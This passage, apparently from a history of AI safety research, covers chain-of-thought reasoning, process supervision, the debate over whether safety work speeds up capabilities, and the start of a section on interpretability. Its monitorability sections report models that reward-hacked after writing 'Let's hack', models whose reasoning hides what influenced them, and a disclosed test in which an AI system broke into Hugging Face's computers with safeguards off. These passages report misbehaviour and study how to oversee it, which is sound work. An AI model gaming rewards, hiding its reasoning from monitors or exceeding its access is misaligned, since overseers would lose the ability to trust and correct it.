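That soon changed, at least for tasks with checkable answers. By 2025 companies were getting large gains in mathematics and programming by rewarding models for answers that a computer could verify. Human preferences still shape how chatbots behave, often with AI systems doing part of the judging, but they are no longer the main way reinforcement learning makes models more capable. The newer training keeps step 3 of RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic checker. Engineers who had learned to run reinforcement learning on large language models for RLHF could reuse that experience, and this may turn out to be a larger capabilities externality than ChatGPT's publicity. Christiano and Habryka did not count this effect in 2023. Its size depends on how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning rather than from letting models write out longer reasoning before they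 answer.

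## Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models, 2020 to 2026

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before it gives its answer. Google researchers made the technique famous in 2022 by showing that it raised models' scores on arithmetic and other multi-step tasks. Safety researchers became interested because people can read the reasoning and look for signs of trouble. Nobody doubts that the technique improves capabilities, and the argument has been over whether people who worry about AI should help advance it. The RLHF dispute, by contrast, was about how much a safety method had done for capabilities.

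### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the one before. If the first token has to be the answer, the whole calculation must fit into those layers. A model that writes down intermediate results first can use them in later runs, which lets it carry out far longer calculations than a single run would allow.

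Splitting a problem up also makes each step easier. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, illustrates this with a toy model in which a problem takes *n* steps and one mistake ruins the answer:

**chance of a correct answer = (chance of getting one step right)ⁿ**

A model with a 90 percent chance of getting each step right solves 59 percent of five-step problems. At 99 percent per step, it solves 95 percent. Branwen guessed that achieving a similar improvement only by making the model larger might require more than ten times the scale.

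Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the effect without any extra training. They put eight solved examples in front of each question, either with the answers alone or with the reasoning spelled out. These are some of their results on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems:

| Model | Parameters | Answers alone | With chain of thought |
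|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Google's largest PaLM model beat the previous record of 55 percent, set by a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and performed slightly worse than they did without it.

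Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the written reasoning mattered. The large LaMDA scored 6.4 percent when it wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, about the same as with answers alone, and 6.1 percent when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. So the written steps were helping to produce the answer, which is what makes them worth reading. The researchers called a chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that nobody could yet fully explain how a model computes an answer.

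### Who had the idea, and when

Christiano described something similar to chain-of-thought reasoning in a 2015 post and a 2016 proposal, years before any model could use it. He imagined systems that would solve hard problems by splitting them into parts and reasoning through them in steps. Publishing this had no visible effect on capabilities, presumably because language models were then far too small to benefit.

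OpenAI announced GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. The model failed at most simple multiplication. By July, early users of OpenAI's service and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had discovered on their own that they could get the right answer by setting up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem. Some of them posted on the message board 4chan, and The Atlantic ran an article about the episode in April 2026.

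One early demonstration came out of discussions about AI safety. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), Zachary Robertson got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by having one copy of the model pick out the first item and another keep a running total. He called the stages "factoring" and "amplification", Christiano's terms. He also wrote that the idea was unoriginal and that anybody patient could reproduce his results in an hour.

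Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited these users and gave much the same explanation as above for why the trick works. They suggested all-purpose prompts such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". The results were still rough. In one example, they asked GPT-3 for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x², and it went through some steps and arrived at 27 instead of 81.

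Google's paper followed in January 2022. Four months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the solved examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Adding that sentence raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. Reynolds and McDonell had used almost the same sentence fifteen months earlier.

This history makes chain of thought about as replaceable as a technique can be. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try it in an afternoon and see the improvement at once. Branwen's page also mentions the volunteer research group EleutherAI and several academic groups as having rediscovered it. If a safety researcher had found it first and kept quiet, others would probably have found it within weeks. With RLHF, by contrast, a company needed paid raters and a working reinforcement learning system before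 it saw any benefit.

But a year and a half passed between the players' discovery and Google's paper, and for much of that time researchers kept testing models by asking for immediate answers. A careful paper with benchmark scores, published in the autumn of 2020, might have brought the method into general use a year earlier. Convincing the field took more work than finding the trick, so a safety researcher who writes up something hobbyists already know can still speed up capabilities somewhat.

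### Safety researchers take it up

In November 2021, before Google's paper came out, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a new dataset and a further $1 million for producing it at scale. The dataset would consist of text adventures in which the writers recorded the thinking behind each turn of the story. MIRI wanted to test whether training on these records would make language models easier to understand. It acknowledged in the announcement that the training might also make them more capable, though that was not the goal.

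MIRI went ahead with the dataset even though Muehlhauser and Salamon had called, while at MIRI, for safety work to outpace capabilities work. Eight examples in a prompt turned out to be enough to get step-by-step reasoning from a large model. The dataset therefore probably had little to add to capabilities, and there was also less reason to pay people to write it.

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, then in a training programme for alignment researchers, proposed what she called externalized reasoning oversight. The aim was to make a language model think out loud and then to supervise the reasoning as well as the answer. She divided the work into three parts:

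1. Researchers would test whether the written reasoning really leads to the answer, for example by changing a step and seeing whether the conclusion changes.
2. They would build models that depend more on written reasoning, perhaps by giving them fewer layers.
3. Automated tools would check the reasoning before the system acted on it, and would stop the action if they found something like a plan to deceive people.

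Lanham also considered training models to reason in ways people approve of, but warned that this might teach them to write acceptable reasoning without changing what they do.

One commenter objected that an AI system might do enormous damage as a side effect, the way people destroy habitats, without ever writing about harming anyone. Lanham accepted that her method would not catch this. She was trying to detect reasoning that people would reject if they saw it, and thought there would be other dangers to deal with separately.

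Other commenters worried that systems that have to explain their decisions might lose out to systems that don't, because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. One thought that larger models trained as a single whole would win in the long run, but he saw some hope in mathematics and programming. People already write out their reasoning in those fields, and progress there might be enough to transform the economy.

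The externality objection is weak against Lanham's proposal because she relied on a technique that was already public, and giving a model fewer layers would tend to make it worse. The objection is stronger against an OpenAI project to improve the reasoning itself.

### Process supervision

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to maths problems. With outcome supervision, the reward model learns from whether the final answer is right. With process supervision, it learns from people's judgements of each step. The researchers collected 800,000 such judgements on 75,000 solutions, and they published them for others to use. The reward model then scored a solution by multiplying its estimates for the individual steps:

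**score = chance that step 1 is right × chance that step 2 is right × …**

A solution with ten steps at 98 percent each gets a score of 82 percent. If one of those steps is at 30 percent instead, the score falls to 25 percent, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

To test the reward models, the researchers had a version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome-supervised model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey that converts such gains into equivalent training compute, puts the improvement at about 8 percent. On recent science and maths exams that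 GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the scores were 72.9 percent with process supervision and 63.8 percent with outcome supervision. The outcome-supervised model had been trained on about ten times as many solutions, so a shortage of data does not explain its lower scores. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of reward model on identical solutions.

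Lightman and colleagues thought process supervision was safer too. A model trained only on final answers can be rewarded for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it may learn to exploit this. Rewarding each step encourages reasoning that people understand and endorse. Since the safer method also performed better, the researchers said it had a negative alignment tax, and they hoped companies would adopt it for that reason. As with InstructGPT's low alignment tax, a critic could cite the same result as evidence that safety research advances capabilities.

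The experiment only partly supports either reading. The reward model chose among finished solutions, and the researchers deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment did not show how rewarding individual steps affects a model's own reasoning. An earlier DeepMind comparison on grade-school problems had found that the two methods produced about the same number of correct final answers. Lightman and colleagues also said they did not know whether their result would hold outside mathematics.

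### Are agents made of readable steps safer?

Christiano made a broader argument about language-model agents in a 2023 post on publishing information about AI capabilities. These agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly, giving it small tasks and passing the results along in ordinary language. He argued that, at a given level of capability, AI is safer the more it relies on such agents and the less on very large models, because people can check each step and developers have less reason to train for results by methods nobody understands. He also thought a smaller model was less likely to be deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal.

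He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, partly because of an argument about overhang. But he was hesitant about deliberately speeding them up as a safety project and strongly discouraged others from trying. He thought it would achieve little for the effort. A commenter added that companies would build agents by default, so safety researchers had no need to help, and was unsure whether making agents more elaborate was safer than improving the models inside them.

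Christiano's comparison holds only "at a given level of capability". By his reasoning, the world is safer if better agents allow companies to manage with smaller models. But the market does not oblige companies to stop at a given level, and if they build better agents and larger models at the same time, the agents add to total capability and his comparison does not apply.

Oliver Habryka, Christiano's opponent in the RLHF dispute, replied that agents would not stay readable. He saw little evidence that splitting tasks among copies of a model helped, and he thought AutoGPT, the best-known agent of the time, did not work. He thought the fastest way to make good agents was end-to-end reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks, which would not produce anything easy to check. As capabilities grew, he expected chains of thought to reflect less and less of what models were doing, and other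 methods inside the model to take over. He therefore considered agents one of the worst routes to advanced AI.

Another commenter pointed to experiments showing that the structure around the model helped Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing programs. Habryka called it a good example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get further with reinforcement learning. Christiano offered to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning would keep widening. He also guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from RLHF.

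### What reasoning models settled

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying exam for the US maths olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, which did not have this training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained a similar model, R1. For maths and programming, DeepSeek based rewards mainly on the final answer, and it reported that reward models for individual steps had not helped enough to justify the extra computation.

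Habryka had been right about the training method, and Christiano was clearly wrong to guess that its effect would be small. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), by May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. But Christiano would have won the bet he offered. The gap between immediate answers and written reasoning widened, and the reasoning was still mostly in words that people could follow. Habryka had predicted that something inside the model would replace written reasoning, but this had not happened in the leading systems of 2025.

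The results also bear on process supervision. OpenAI's list of foundational contributors to o1 includes Lightman, Kosaraju and their senior colleague Karl Cobbe, along with Jason Wei, who had moved there from Google. OpenAI published few details of o1's training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the work on supervising individual steps contributed. If DeepSeek's experience is typical, the method itself contributed little to reasoning models and advanced capabilities less than the 2023 results suggested, apart from what the people involved had learned. The hope that companies would adopt a safer method because it performed better also went largely unfulfilled.

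### A fragile opportunity

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper on monitoring models by reading their reasoning. The paper gave two reasons why this can work. Models of the usual design have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they often do so on easier tasks even when they could manage without it. Models that cheated in training had sometimes written "Let's hack" beforehand, and automated monitors that read the reasoning could catch more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only the actions.

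The researchers did not claim that a chain of thought is a complete record of a model's reasoning. Earlier experiments had shown that models can leave out what influenced them. In one, the correct option in every solved example was A, and the models started choosing A but gave other reasons for it. Some harmful acts may also need little reasoning. As models become able to do more without writing, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning. In a later exchange under Habryka's comment, one participant argued that models were still poor at combining even two or three facts without writing. Another replied that models got almost all questions right immediately and needed written reasoning only for the hardest ones.

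Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. Heavy training on results alone does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning in clear English. New designs might let models reason at length without producing text. Developers might also train the reasoning directly to make it shorter or more presentable, which could make it a less accurate guide to how the model reaches its decisions.

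That last danger includes process supervision. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had recommended rewarding reasoning that people endorse, and Anthropic had written that this kind of learning might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems. Two years later, leading safety researchers were warning developers to be careful with it, for much the same reason Lanham had given. Researchers had never fully agreed on this. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a senior author on the 2025 paper, recalled that many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid training on the reasoning for safety reasons, while perhaps five to ten people at his own company had favoured such training. He still favoured it, and the paper leaves room for his view, since a developer might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a much better aligned model.

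The externality objection is weak against work on keeping models' reasoning readable. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make models reason at length and would have done so without help from safety researchers, but they have less reason to care whether people can follow the reasoning. The capability gain is thus much more replaceable than the safety gain, so replaceability works as a defence here. The same defence would not have excused a safety researcher who sped up reasoning models in the hope that their reasoning would stay readable, because nobody could promise that it would.

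### Whether developers will preserve it

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding on training and release. If the reasoning became harder to read during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the paper's expert contributors, welcomed the paper because everybody in the field would now know the danger, but noted that it "doesn't commit anyone to anything". He expected companies to be tempted to penalise models for alarming thoughts, since this would reduce bad behaviour in the short run and look better to the public.

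By 2026 companies were using automated monitors of this kind on deployed systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in an issue brief that chains of thought are often "meaningfully correlated" with a model's high-level reasoning but not guaranteed to match it. Researchers outside the companies also rely on chains of thought. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, call simply reading the chain of thought one of the best current safety techniques, so effective that it is hard to tell whether more elaborate methods improve on it.

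Some safety researchers want models to depend more on written reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a project at Geodesic Research, a safety research group, to design models that do more of their reasoning in text, much as Lanham had suggested. These models will have to compete with ones that lack this constraint, and there is some evidence that making reasoning more readable can reduce performance. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, the reasoning became easier to read, but the model performed slightly worse.

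At a workshop on the subject in July 2026, several participants wanted to ban designs that would let models reason at length without writing their reasoning down. But one interpretability researcher who attended argued that chain of thought had lasted because it made models more capable, and that companies would choose performance if it came into conflict with readability. He wanted more work on tools that examine what happens inside the model. The day after the workshop, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI did not publish the system's reasoning with that disclosure, so outsiders could not judge whether a monitor reading it would have raised the alarm in time.

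## The proposed rule that safety work should not raise capabilities, 2022 to 2024

The disputes over RLHF and chain of thought were mostly about work that researchers had already done. In June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, two machine learning researchers proposed a rule that people could apply before they started a project. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, asked safety researchers to show that their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In a more cautious version of the rule, safety research should avoid raising general capabilities at all. (An x-risk is an existential risk.)

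### Three models on a graph

They used "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning about typical problems and making decisions in typical environments. They did not consider these good or bad in themselves. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but can also do more damage if it has bad aims or a malicious user.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated the rule with a graph that has a safety metric on one axis and general capabilities on the other. A researcher starts with model A and wants to raise its safety score. One approach produces model B, which scores higher on safety than A but is no more capable. Another produces model C, which is both safer by that metric and more capable. If the researcher publishes only the safety scores, B and C look equally successful. But the extra intelligence in C might help or harm safety, so its overall effect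 is unclear. They called such increases in capability "capabilities externalities".

They advised researchers to report changes in both the safety metric and a measure that correlates with general capability, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs.

Their running example is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs or events unlike those a system has seen before. An operator might use it to notice that somebody is misusing a model, or that the model has started doing something new. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random ordinary case, so guessing scores 50 percent.

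Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy. More accurate ordinary image classifiers also tended to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. Other methods improved detection without changing accuracy much. A new method's detection score should therefore be compared with the score expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy. If raising accuracy from 75 to 80 percent usually raises the detection score from 70 to 74, a method that reaches 80 percent accuracy and a detection score of 75 has gained only one point beyond what the higher accuracy would usually bring. In 2024, a team that included Hendrycks and Mazeika made a similar comparison for many safety benchmarks.

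Some safety goals have to be split up before the rule can apply to them. Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and says each time that it is 90 percent sure. Teaching it more facts so that it gets 80 right improves its accuracy, which is a gain in general capabilities. Teaching it to say that it is 60 percent sure improves its calibration without adding to its knowledge. Honesty means that the model's answers match what it internally represents as true. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

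They made a similar distinction about human values. They wrote that training a model on what users prefer in summaries or computer code can amount to making it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They cited OpenAI's InstructGPT as one example. They suggested that researchers could instead teach models about things people have long valued for their own sake, such as friendship and knowledge.

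### The x-risk sheet

The paper comes with a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, that researchers can fill in about their own work. It has fifteen questions, seven with written answers and eight with boxes to tick. The first eight questions are about how the work might make advanced AI safer, the next six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One of these was a well-known 2018 paper on adversarial training, a method of protecting image classifiers against tiny changes to a picture that make them misidentify it. During training, an attacking program alters each picture in the most damaging way it can find within a set limit, and the network learns to classify the altered pictures correctly. These are some of the answers, shortened:

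| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training much more expensive |
| How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | Other research has used adversarial training to improve language models |
| Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | No |
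| Does it advance general goals such as reasoning, efficiency or helpfulness? | No |
| Does it trade off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness? | Yes |

The last answer counts against the method. According to the guidance for that question, a strong trade-off is evidence that companies will not use a method unless regulations force them to, and according to the filled-in sheet, most image classifiers in real use do without adversarial training. The method does well on the balance between safety and capabilities partly because it makes models worse, which is also why hardly anybody uses it. InstructGPT, with its low alignment tax, was in the opposite position. To satisfy the whole sheet, a method must involve almost no trade-off and add almost nothing to capabilities, which is difficult, though some work on anomaly detection seems to do it.

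The question about hastening risks is the most useful one on the sheet because it requires researchers to argue against their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered it for one of their projects, a set of text adventures for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments in reasonable time, they had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 faster, and they admitted that this contributed to capabilities. They considered the effect small because other tools already gave similar speed-ups, an argument from replaceability that is easy to believe in this case.

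### Waiting for better models, or racing to build them

Hendrycks and Mazeika replied to two arguments for raising capabilities in the name of safety. The first was that some long-term safety problems cannot be studied until models reason better. They answered that researchers could already work on plenty of important and neglected problems. They added that capabilities research was obviously not neglected, so safety researchers could study better models once the rest of the field had built them.

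Christiano's experience supports them, since most of the work he hoped to build on RLHF had to wait for larger models anyway. But their answer assumes that safety researchers will have access to the better models when they arrive and enough time to study them, and a researcher outside the leading companies might not.

The other argument was that an organisation with the best motives should race ahead so that it controls the first very powerful AI. Several laboratories have used versions of this argument to justify working at the frontier. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They added that even with such a lead, racing might reduce risk less than spending the same resources on safety research.

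### A ratio or a difference

Christiano rejected the rule in a forum discussion in 2023. Work on robustness and RLHF makes AI systems more useful as well as safer, and he thought that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. He did not consider the tradeoff "even close". He estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored the side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. If the same number worked only on capabilities, he expected a speedup of only about 3 percent, because researchers get in one another's way and much of the progress comes from computing power.

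He also thought a ratio was the wrong thing to maximise. One unit of safety with no capabilities gain has an infinitely good ratio, but he would rather have ten units of safety and one of capabilities. He proposed a subtraction instead:

**value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration**

X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety progress. The project with no externality produces one unit of safety progress, so it is worth 1. The other produces 10 units of safety progress and one unit of acceleration, so it is worth 10 − X, or 5 if X is 5. The first project is better only if X is above 9. Christiano is right on this point, because a ratio ignores how much good a project does. It would rank a tiny project that harms nobody above one that solves most of the problem but causes some acceleration.

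A defender of the rule partly agreed with him, but distinguished between what makes a choice right and how people should choose. The defender argued that even if the aim is a better balance between safety and capabilities, researchers who judge each case separately will be uncertain, under competitive pressure, and tempted to justify what they already wanted to do. A simple instruction to minimize externalities is harder to rationalize away. The defender thought this mattered even more if many more people were to work on safety, and blamed InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward and drawing many billions of dollars into AI.

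Christiano answered that this should be decided by estimating the harms and benefits, since most of the good arguments for following strict moral rules did not apply to it. But people break promises and cheat in small ways for much the same reasons that the defender gave, and rules are useful there because each exception looks harmless to the person making it. His position depends on the difference between the harms and benefits being so large that even biased people would judge correctly which is greater.

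### The three-factor estimate

Somebody did then supply numbers. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post from Conjecture, an AI safety company, called for much more restraint. A commenter replied that a useful version of the post would have to be quantitative, and offered an estimate much like Christiano's with three factors:

- **A** is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter put it at 1 to 10 percent.
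- **B** is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess was 10 percent.
- **C** is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The guess was 10, because many other useful preparations also lose a month.

**harm of the externalities / benefit of the safety work = A × B × C**

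An example with the upper figure for A shows why the factors multiply. In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. They make up a tenth of the field and have a tenth of the effect on capabilities that they could have, so they also bring powerful AI forward by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. Each hour of acceleration cancels ten hours of safety progress, so the harm is about three days out of the month, or 10 percent. With A at 1 percent, the harm is 1 percent.

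The result changes in proportion to each factor:

| Assumption | A | B | C | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small safety field | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Larger safety field | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Safety work speeds up capabilities as much as direct work does | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Safety work speeds them up ten times as much | 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |
| Acceleration is ten times worse than the commenter thought | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |

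The externality objection gets stronger as the safety field grows. When the field is small, each member contributes a large share of all safety research and a tiny share of capabilities research. As it grows, the same person doing the same work adds proportionally less to safety.

The commenter thought most of the disagreement was about B. Many people in the safety community seemed to put it near 100 percent, and nearer 1,000 percent for good alignment work. In the discussion with Christiano, somebody defended such a high figure by arguing that people who worry about advanced AI are unusually good at picturing it and look for designs more interesting than bigger networks. The main example was RLHF. Christiano replied that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that the field had consistently overrated cleverness compared with spending money on larger models. He thought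 that if safety-minded people had sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner, especially through GPT-3, and that they had done this deliberately.

C is just as uncertain. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment research has to proceed step by step, whereas many people can do capabilities research at the same time. If he is right, hiring more safety researchers later cannot make up for a lost month, and C should be higher. The commenter disagreed and thought Soares had given no real evidence.

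The commenter's own final figure was about 1 percent. This is lower than most of the range above because research is only one cause of faster AI, along with better chips, experience with products and the training of new staff. The commenter put research's share at less than 30 percent. The commenter also guessed that avoiding 30 percent of all safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30 percent. The upper end cannot be literally right, since four times 30 percent is more than all safety work, but even a 30 percent loss is a lot to accept for removing a harm of 10 percent or less.

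However, the estimate is about the average safety project, and the objection is usually about particular ones. Suppose that twenty projects produce equal benefits, and that their total harm is 10 percent of their total benefit. If one project causes all the harm, it does twice as much harm as good. A rule against every externality would then be wasteful, but someone ought to stop that project. RLHF is the obvious candidate for such an outlier, and an average for the field does not measure its value.

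The estimate also depends on the assumption that a month of safety research produces a month of real safety. The commenter suspected that many critics did not believe this. If so, their main complaint is that the research does not work, and they would make it even if the research had no effect on capabilities.

### The case for more restraint

In August 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI safety worked roughly as if oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community", went to the same parties and moved between each other's jobs. The comparison makes the social arrangement look odd, as he intended, but it fits the externality objection only loosely. A campaigner who takes a job at an oil company works on oil, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company may work on safety all day and still make the product better.

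*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputed Christiano's defence of RLHF. Christiano had claimed that others would have built it anyway. The Conjecture writers replied that markets are efficient only when informed people work hard to make them so, and that few researchers were at the cutting edge before ChatGPT. They also said that small accelerations compound, and illustrated this with an exponential curve for AI progress and a second curve with a small early boost, which reached the danger level much sooner.

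Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out in the comments that the "small" boost in the drawing was not small. Another commenter noticed that the second curve was about twice as high as the first. Shah also argued that considering compounding adds nothing when growth is exponential. If capabilities double every year, a sudden gain of 1 percent brings every later level forward by about five days, whether it is one year away or twenty. The field would have needed those five days to make the same gain by itself.

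One of the Conjecture writers replied that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment, growing at 20 percent a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. The investment would grow to about $12.4 billion, but if everyone else's investment grows at the same rate, the lead measured in days stays the same. Somebody else suggested that compounding might matter if progress followed a steeper curve than an exponential. Even then, it would not matter as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, because a boost just moves the field along the same curve. Compounding would matter if the boost changed the curve, for instance by persuading companies to spend a larger share of their income on AI for years afterwards. Habryka thought ChatGPT had done this, a claim that needs evidence about investors.

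The writers also warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, the contributions would add up. This is true, but the three-factor estimate already includes their sum, since A covers the whole safety field.

They had a better argument about the burden of proof. Money, prestige and excitement all favour capabilities research, so people will find plausible justifications for it faster than they find the flaws. A single group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everybody. The writers concluded that advancing capabilities should require an overwhelming case. Shah replied that this did not describe the alignment researchers he knew, who felt uncomfortable about contributing to a danger and whose friends and colleagues expected them to work on safety. Each description is probably accurate for some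 workplaces, and a researcher whose employer profits from better models has more reason than one at a university to distrust a convenient conclusion.

One commenter on overhang calculated that acceleration would do no net harm if half of it was later lost and time close to the danger was twice as valuable as time now. The commenter thought the world would probably have been better off with GPT-3 in 2010, and that faster progress became harmful around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture replied that the turning point was about GPT-2. By 2023 neither side wanted AI to go faster, and both worried more about people who speed it up deliberately for the sake of safety than about people who do so by accident.

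### Capability and doing what the user wants

The rule works only if people can tell a gain in general capabilities from a gain in safety. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two meanings of "capability": what a system can do, and how well people can use it to get what they want. In the second sense, alignment research improves capability by definition, because its purpose is to make AI systems do what people want. The post's example is a household robot that cleans well but occasionally kills a baby. Nobody could sell the robot with that fault, so the safety research that fixes it also makes the robot a viable product.

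The two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same work. Someone following Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure correlates of general capability could have chosen the standard tests on which InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, and concluded that RLHF had no externality. But their x-risk sheet lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" among the general goals that count as capabilities, and by that list RLHF did have one. The sheet's answer is more sensible, since following instructions made the models valuable to customers, but it depends on defining general capabilities to include part of doing what the user wants.

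Christiano applied this point to work that the rule was supposed to allow. Companies held back from using AI because it was unreliable and confidently made false statements, so any work on robustness or honesty that succeeded in practice would make AI more valuable. He complained that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that raised the value of AI in the short term, which he found too fuzzy to support the argument.

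The rule's defender answered that general capabilities meant abilities useful for almost everything, such as reasoning, planning and prediction, not commercial value. The defender conceded that safety has commercial value, but argued that it speeds up AI development very little compared with direct work on capabilities. Objecting to every such effect would also mean objecting to talk about existential risk, since that draws attention and investment to AI. The defender wanted to use measurements to decide what counts as safety work. If adversarial robustness became the best way to improve ImageNet accuracy, the defender argued, capabilities researchers would rush into it and safety researchers should work on something else.

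That makes the rule workable for anomaly detection, calibration and the search for hidden behaviour in models, where a researcher can hold ordinary performance fixed and see what else changes. It does not cover increased investment in AI, which is how Habryka thought RLHF had done most of its harm.

Even in the narrower sense of what a system can do, some safety goals seem to require new abilities. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of learning people's preferences from their behaviour, which may require a very good model of human psychology. The post suggests instead that projects be chosen by how much outsiders can add. They add most in theoretical work that would help everyone but that no single company can profit from, and least in making companies' products behave well, since companies already have good reason to do that themselves.

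Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, tried in 2024 to define alignment research without contrasting it with capabilities research. He thought "aligned" and "capable" described AI systems better than research projects, because valuable alignment research often improves capabilities too. He proposed defining it as research that focuses on the worst things a model might do rather than its average performance, or that tries to understand scientifically how models think. This definition would include searching for hidden backdoors, even if companies made money from it, but would mostly exclude collecting more ratings to make a chatbot slightly more pleasant.

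The definition lets people describe a project without first predicting its effect on AI progress. They still have to judge separately whether the project is safe to publish, because scientific understanding of how a network works might also help somebody build a better one.

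## Interpretability research and whether to publish it, 2022 to 2026

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. Mechanistic interpretability, its most ambitious branch, tries to identify the actual computations, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program. Studying a model does not make that model more capable, so interpretability largely satisfies a rule against raising capabilities. Some people worry, however, that others will use the findings to build better models. This worry was mostly theoretical until December 2022, when academic researchers presented a new design for language models and credited an interpretability result from Anthropic as part of the motivation.

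### Induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up patterns as a text goes on. It lets the model predict later words better than earlier ones, and it lets a user teach the model a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for the mechanism behind it.

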